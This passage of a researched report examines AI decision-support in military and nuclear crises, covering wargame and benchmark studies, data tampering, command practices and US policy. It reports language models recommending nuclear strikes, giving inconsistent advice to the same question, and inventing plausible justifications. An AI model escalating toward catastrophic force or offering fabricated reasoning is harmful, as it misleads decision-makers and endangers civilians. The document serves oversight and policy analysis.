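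Part of the gap between this figure and Payne's 95 percent arises because this one is a share of answers and Payne's is a share of games. Payne's average game had about 16 turns, and therefore about 31 choices by the two sides. If each choice had a 2 percent chance of being a nuclear strike, nearly half of the games would include at least one. The rest of the gap probably reflects how the games worked. The models were competing for territory, each turn followed from earlier threats, and the rules rewarded the side that escalated further. Differences between the models may also explain some of it, since only GPT-5.2 took part in both studies.

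The benchmark also showed that a model's advice can change even when the question stays the same. All five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation questions. On 24 percent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in at least one answer and a non-nuclear option in another. DeepSeek did this on 42 percent of questions and Gemini on 13 percent. Two ministers who asked the same model the same question could therefore come to a meeting with very different advice, each unaware that the other's answer was possible. A more consistent model is not necessarily more restrained, since Gemini was the most consistent but also recommended nuclear use most often, at 1.9 percent.

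The country a model was advising affected its answers more than the added pressure did. On average, the models chose the nuclear options in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in doctrine. Adding sentences that described a threat to the country's survival and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike raised the rate of nuclear answers for three of the eight models, by 4 to 8 percentage points. None of the questions tested a deadline, so the benchmark can't confirm or refute Payne's main result.

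The list of answers also limited what the models could recommend. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of the questions, models chose it in 19 percent of escalation cases. They often proposed a mixture, such as diplomacy with a threat in reserve. The reviewers could match most of these proposals to one of the original options. A real adviser could suggest asking for more information or calling the other government, which may be the most useful advice in a crisis.

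### A human leader with an AI adviser

None of these studies tested a human leader with an AI adviser. The 2023 game used only human players, and the other two studies used only AI models. The 9 percent of human teams that used nuclear weapons also isn't comparable to the 95 percent of Payne's games in which they were used, because each human team made one plan per crisis against an imaginary enemy, while the models made a series of moves against a live one.

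The human game is the better guide to how leaders might react because its players argued in groups, as cabinets do, and a group can stop one member from doing something reckless. One player reported being "overruled and impeached" as head of state for wanting to use nuclear weapons. The random assignment also makes it fairly safe to say that the exploit changed the teams' behaviour. But the players had nothing at stake, and the game lasted only three hours. Fear for their families or several nights without sleep might have made them more or less cautious.

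The model studies are more useful for finding faults in AI advice. Researchers can ask a model the same question thousands of times, which they couldn't do with a president, and discover that its answer depends on chance or on the country's name. But the results apply only to the model versions and instructions tested. A defence ministry would give its system secret documents, other software and its own rules, and each of these could change what the system recommends.

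How leaders would act on this advice is harder to predict. A leader might dismiss a suggested nuclear threat, or might take it more seriously because it came with a fluent explanation. Jensen and colleagues worry that software that suggests nuclear threats so readily could make such threats seem normal. The experiments on officers and cadets showed that people sometimes follow bad advice or ignore good advice, but the stakes were too low to show how a president would respond.

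In the 2023 study, the riskiest teams were those that felt sure their exploit would work, and Schneider says in the interview that current AI products tend to make their users feel confident. A leader who asks an AI-DSS whether a cyberattack on the enemy's NC3 will succeed might receive a precise-looking estimate based on very little data, since nobody can rehearse such an attack on the real system. An intruder in the software could make the estimate worse, but even an ordinary error could be enough to give the leader false confidence.

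Researchers could test this by rerunning the second crisis, giving every team the exploit and half of them an AI adviser. The adviser would be reducing the danger if the teams that had it questioned more carefully whether the exploit would work. If those teams instead attacked the enemy's nuclear forces more often, the adviser would be adding to the overconfidence that led some of the original teams to use nuclear weapons.

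## How can commanders keep deciding well while their information is under attack?

In wargames, many teams that learned of a flaw in their nuclear command system planned to patch it. A real headquarters may have to decide before its engineers find the flaw. In the meantime, its commanders can let units act without new orders, confirm reports through another channel, or wait. Each option helps against some attacks but leaves the force more exposed to others.

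### Mission command

Mission command helps against jamming because fewer decisions have to pass through the jammed headquarters. Suppose a colonel orders a battalion to keep the enemy from crossing a river before dark, and lets the battalion choose its own positions. If the radios fail and the enemy turns up at a different bridge, the battalion can move there without asking.

Letting a missile battery fire without waiting for headquarters can save a lot of time. In the launcher example, a headquarters without AI needed 60 minutes to strike, and the launcher left after 45. If the drone's report went straight to a battery with authority to fire at any launcher in its area, the battery could skip the 25 minutes that the headquarters spends on courses of action, the commander's choice and the order, and hit the launcher after 35 minutes. That would save five minutes more than the AI-DSS did.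 Jamming the headquarters would also no longer delay the strike.

But the battery knows less than the headquarters. It may not have heard that a friendly patrol has moved close to the launcher, or that the two governments started talks an hour ago. Iran's experience is fairly good evidence that advance instructions keep a force fighting, but the attack on Oman raises doubts about how well they keep it under control.

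Commanders can reduce this danger by delegating some actions and withholding others. A unit that loses contact in a crisis might have permission to move, hide and defend itself, but not to fire across the border. Its authority could also expire after 12 hours unless headquarters renews it, which would make a ceasefire easier to enforce. However, an enemy who knew the time limit could jam the unit for 12 hours and leave it without permission to defend itself.

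Mission command gives less protection against false data. A lieutenant who can see the ground may notice that a report is wrong, but one who relies on a corrupted map will act on its errors without a superior to object. Delegating authority to use nuclear weapons in advance carries the same risk, with far worse consequences.

Some officers want to extend mission command to software. Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, argues that the Pentagon should place AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, under human commanders who give them an aim and accept responsibility for the results. The agents would run on models the unit controls, so they would keep working if the unit lost its link to a distant data centre. Nichols tested the idea at home with dozens of agents that search for underpriced computer hardware, where a mistake costs only the price of a graphics card.

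Nichols also describes tests in which an Anthropic model completed a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts but twice failed a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. An agent's success at a hard task is therefore not a safe reason to expect it to manage an easier one, though a colonel who has watched a captain run a difficult river crossing can reasonably expect the captain to manage a roadblock. Commanders would have to test an agent on each kind of task before letting it act alone.

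### Independent channels and sensors

A backup communication link, like the general's second sensor, is useful only if it is independent of the main one. If two links each fail in 10% of attacks, for unrelated reasons, both will fail in only 1%. But if both run through the same satellite, they could fail together in 10%. Before paying for a backup, a force needs to find out what it would share with the main system, such as power supplies, software or suppliers.

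Backups cost money even when nobody needs them, and they have to be in place before the attack. Ukraine had its landlines in place, but the Patriot crew had no link to headquarters.

Checking also takes time, but it adds less delay if it runs alongside other work. Adding a 10-minute check to the AI-aided launcher cycle made the strike too late. If a second team instead starts the check at minute 10, when the analyst has identified the launcher, it finishes at minute 20, just before the staff write the order. The strike still lands at minute 40, but the force needs extra people and sensors for the check.

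Staff can recover from an integrity attack with less work if they keep dated copies of important databases offline. Suppose an intruder changes one of 10,000 target records in a month when analysts legitimately change 300. Comparing the database with last month's copy leaves 301 records to examine. At 20 minutes each, that takes about 100 hours, while examining all 10,000 would take more than 3,300. The comparison would not find a record that was already wrong when staff made the copy, as happened with the school in Minab.

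### Practising with bad data

Commanders can prepare for both kinds of attack by cutting off systems and feeding staffs false reports during exercises. Cutting off Maven shows what a small team can still do by hand and gives the team the practice it needs in choosing which targets to drop.

False reports are harder to train with because a staff can learn to doubt too much. Suppose an exercise includes 40 reports, four of them forged. A staff that rejects everything catches every forgery but also loses 36 true reports. A staff that catches three forgeries and wrongly rejects two true reports would be much more useful in a war. Exercise directors therefore need to score both missed forgeries and rejected true reports, and to run some sessions with no attack.

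The evidence for this training is indirect. The flight-simulator studies suggest that people look first for the faults they have practised, and that they soon learn to ignore or switch off false alarms. An exercise with constant false alarms might teach officers to do the same.

Staff could practise with deliberately corrupted data in AI "sandboxes", computing environments for training and experiments that are isolated from operational systems. The annual US defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to promote these sandboxes, according to Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*. Senators have also proposed a study of how AI affects essential fighting skills, which might show whether officers can still work without the software.

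### Pauses and rechecks

Requiring a pause before an irreversible decision gives officers time to question it. A rule might require a second analyst to check a current image before anyone strikes a building, or require officers to confer with the radar stations after every warning of nuclear attack. NORAD's officers followed a similar routine when they identified the false alarms.

A pause costs nothing if the target can't move and the attack isn't urgent. A mobile launcher, however, could escape during a 10-minute halt.

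An enemy can exploit a badly designed pause. If every suspicious report halts work for 10 minutes, six suspicious reports an hour will stop a headquarters completely. It is safer for staff to keep working through doubtful reports and pause only before a strike. The rule also has to cover what happens if time runs out before staff finish the check. In open war, a commander might fire at a launcher anyway, but in a crisis the default should usually be to hold fire. Otherwise, an attacker could cause a strike by delaying the check.

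### Rules for AI decision support

Software needs further safeguards because it can be wrong in ways its users don't expect. CSET's April 2025 study *AI for Military Decision-Making* recommends that commanders ask whether a system has a clear scope, whether its data support its conclusions, and what the people and software can do together.

Scope matters because a system may fail in surroundings unlike its training data. The study also distinguishes predictions based on physical laws, such as where a missile will land, from predictions about people, which lack accurate models and direct observations. More computing cannot remove the uncertainty about what the enemy will do.

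CSET proposes that commanders set the time, place and circumstances in which a unit may use a system. For example, a commander might allow software to pick out launchers in open desert, where it has been reliable, but not in a city. But a unit may then have to work without the software just when a battle moves somewhere new.

CSET would also require training for operators, and formal examinations for those involved in lethal operations. Whole units would need regular certification, since a skilled operator can still work in a headquarters that ignores warnings. Each unit would have a "responsible AI officer" to record flaws and mistakes and report them upwards. These reports only help if they reach people who can fix the problem, which the analyst's note about the school in Minab never did.

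The display should show where each fact came from and how old it is. But commanders can ignore such warnings, as they reportedly did before the Minab strike. The software could instead withhold a target's coordinates until a named person confirms that the information has been checked again. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the military to name one accountable individual for each engagement that uses AI to generate targets. That would make it harder for three agencies to each assume that another had checked. But people who confirm hundreds of checks a day may start confirming them without looking.

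Rosen and Anderson-Samways also want people to review each AI-generated target carefully at every stage of targeting. If there are six stages and each review takes 10 minutes, reviewing 1,000 targets would take 1,000 hours, or one working day for 125 people. A large military could spare the staff for a campaign it plans months ahead. A team of 20 would need more than six working days, so the reviews would use up much of the labour that Maven is supposed to save.

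They also propose keeping a readable record of the model's reasoning. This would help investigators, but CSET warns that language models can invent justifications, so an officer shouldn't treat a sensible explanation as proof.

Finally, AI systems have to be tested under attack. Rosen and Anderson-Samways suggest realistic simulated "military ranges" that include time pressure and a risk of escalation. In a useful test, one team would jam links, plant decoys and alter records while another team used the software. Evaluators would then compare the second team's decisions with those of a staff working without AI under the same attack.

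None of these proposals has been tested in a crisis. The case for them rests on known failures and on similar practices that have been useful in other dangerous work, such as reporting aircraft accidents.

### The gap in American policy

The main American policy on autonomy in weapons is Pentagon Directive 3000.09, last updated in 2023. It requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and it sets out reviews that a weapon must normally pass. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that it covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not AI decision-support systems that analyse intelligence, recommend targets or rank courses of action.

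The omission rests on the assumption that a person who makes the final decision is exercising judgement. But the software may already have selected which five targets out of 500 that person sees. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, adds that conventional planning involves many people with different expertise who check each other, while it is almost impossible to see how AI reached a plan.

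Other rules do apply to decision support. Commanders must still obey the law of armed conflict. Life.ru's *Пентагон доверит ИИ выбор целей для ударов в будущих войнах* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the Pentagon has revised its targeting doctrine to give AI a larger role. The 2026 defence act also requires security standards against data poisoning and tampering, and a common method for assessing the Pentagon's AI models.

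That assessment method isn't due until June 2027, and the Pentagon has until January 2028 to assess its major systems. Basumallik and colleagues note that a system counts as "major" if it has at least 500 users a year. Software that advises a president and a few generals could have far fewer users, even though its mistakes could matter most.

The administration has pushed for speed. In a January 2026 memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment". On 5 June, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite Directive 3000.09 within 90 days. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the order as a shift from cautious governance to rapid adoption. In a letter responding to the order, Senator Ruben Gallego raised concerns that a quick rewrite could shorten tests or limit the judgement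 of commanders and operators (Gallego, 2026).

### What Congress heard and drafted

On 16 September 2026, witnesses told members of Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions. They said AI was playing a larger part in identifying and recommending targets while leaving humans less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Their testimony challenges Admiral Cooper's written reassurance during the Iran campaign that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot" (quoted by Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco). Cooper and the witnesses could both be right if humans make the final decisions but have too little time for their approval to provide much control.

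The hearing took place before the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan House body that cannot pass legislation. The five witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. Human Rights Watch had argued in June, in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), that civilians are less protected when states accept statistical outputs in place of legal judgement. No Pentagon official was on the witness list, so the hearing was a better guide to the critics' concerns than to how long officers spend on each target.

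The committees that write defence law had already drafted answers. The House Armed Services Committee wanted to close the gap by requiring the Pentagon to write guidelines for AI that would "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force. The guidelines would cover planning and target development as well as weapons, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The Pentagon would have a year to update its policy, which would have to include ways to identify the people responsible for each use of force.

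The Senate Armed Services Committee's version was more detailed. According to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026), it would require the systems it covers to let people intervene and take manual control, and to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. Failures and near misses would be tracked in a central collection. The Pentagon's operational test office would check performance "against adaptive adversaries", which is close to testing under attack. But the Pentagon had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds, which could leave it without the staff to carry out the tests.

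The final version of the 2027 US defence bill, which the House committee released on 8 December (Marcia Smith, *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*, 2026), includes a trial of automated tools for securing the data in AI systems (U.S. House of Representatives, *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). By mid-October the full House had passed its bill, while the Senate text was still the committee's version (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). The earlier drafts show what each committee wanted, but final defence bills often change or drop such provisions.

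### The American and Chinese statement on nuclear weapons

In November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden of the United States and Xi Jinping of China agreed in principle on the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. If each side believes the other, it has less reason to fear that a software error will launch a missile by itself.

The statement does not provide for inspections or define human control, and Biden left office two months after it was made. Because it is not a treaty, a later American or Chinese leader could abandon it without breaking any law, so its value depends on what the current leaders intend. The Senate committee's draft would go further on the American side by prohibiting the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

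Neither measure would stop AI from influencing the person who makes that decision. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a separate ban on AI in nuclear targeting, but the committee left it out. A president who has ten minutes to decide and sees only the software's summary would comply with the wording of the 2024 statement while relying heavily on AI.

### More checking or more speed?

Those who want more checking worry about the harm a wrong strike can do. In a letter to Congress, the American advocacy group ARI (2026) argued that current AI's unreliability and opaque reasoning are unacceptable when it helps decide whether to kill someone. Opponents of more checking worry that it will make a force act too late. If an enemy can strike in 40 minutes and one's own force takes 60 because of its checks, people may die while officers confirm software output that was already correct.

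William Bender, a retired Air Force general, takes a position between the two. He thinks AI planning systems need oversight by Congress, but worries that the rules won't loosen quickly enough as the software improves. A rule that made sense when a system was right 60 percent of the time could be wasteful once it is right 99 percent of the time.

The two sides need to settle how bad a wrong strike is compared with a missed launcher. Suppose software proposes 100 strikes on mobile launchers, but 10 of the targets are not launchers. Without checks, the force hits 90 launchers and makes 10 wrong strikes. Checking the targets prevents eight of the wrong strikes but lets 20 launchers escape, leaving 70 hits and two wrong strikes. The check is worthwhile if a wrong strike is more than 2.5 times as bad as a missed launcher.

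The case for speed is strong when the wrong targets are inflatable decoys in a desert, because each wrong strike wastes a missile. The case for checking is much stronger if they are school buses or if a wrong strike could start a war. When targets can't move, checking requires only labour, because no launchers escape during the delay.

| Decision | Approach that fits |
|---|---|
| Changing radio networks or rerouting supplies | Software acts and people review it afterwards, since mistakes are usually easy to reverse |
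| Shooting down missiles | Automatic fire during a heavy attack, but human consent when friendly or civilian aircraft are nearby and missiles are few |
| Striking a mobile launcher in open war | One independent check alongside the staff's work |
| Striking a building chosen in advance | A full recheck, and no strike while a warning about old data remains |
| Striking across a border in a crisis | A decision by national leaders, with independent sensors and, if possible, a call to the other government |
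| Using nuclear weapons | A human decision based on independent warnings, with no automatic launch if contact fails |

Advocates of speed are right that an opponent won't wait for a review, but this matters less in the lower rows, where acting first on a false report could be the worst outcome. The case for checking is weaker when a real attack is minutes away and every independent sensor is down. Governments have to prepare for that case before the crisis, mainly by hiding, dispersing or protecting their forces well enough that a leader can risk waiting.
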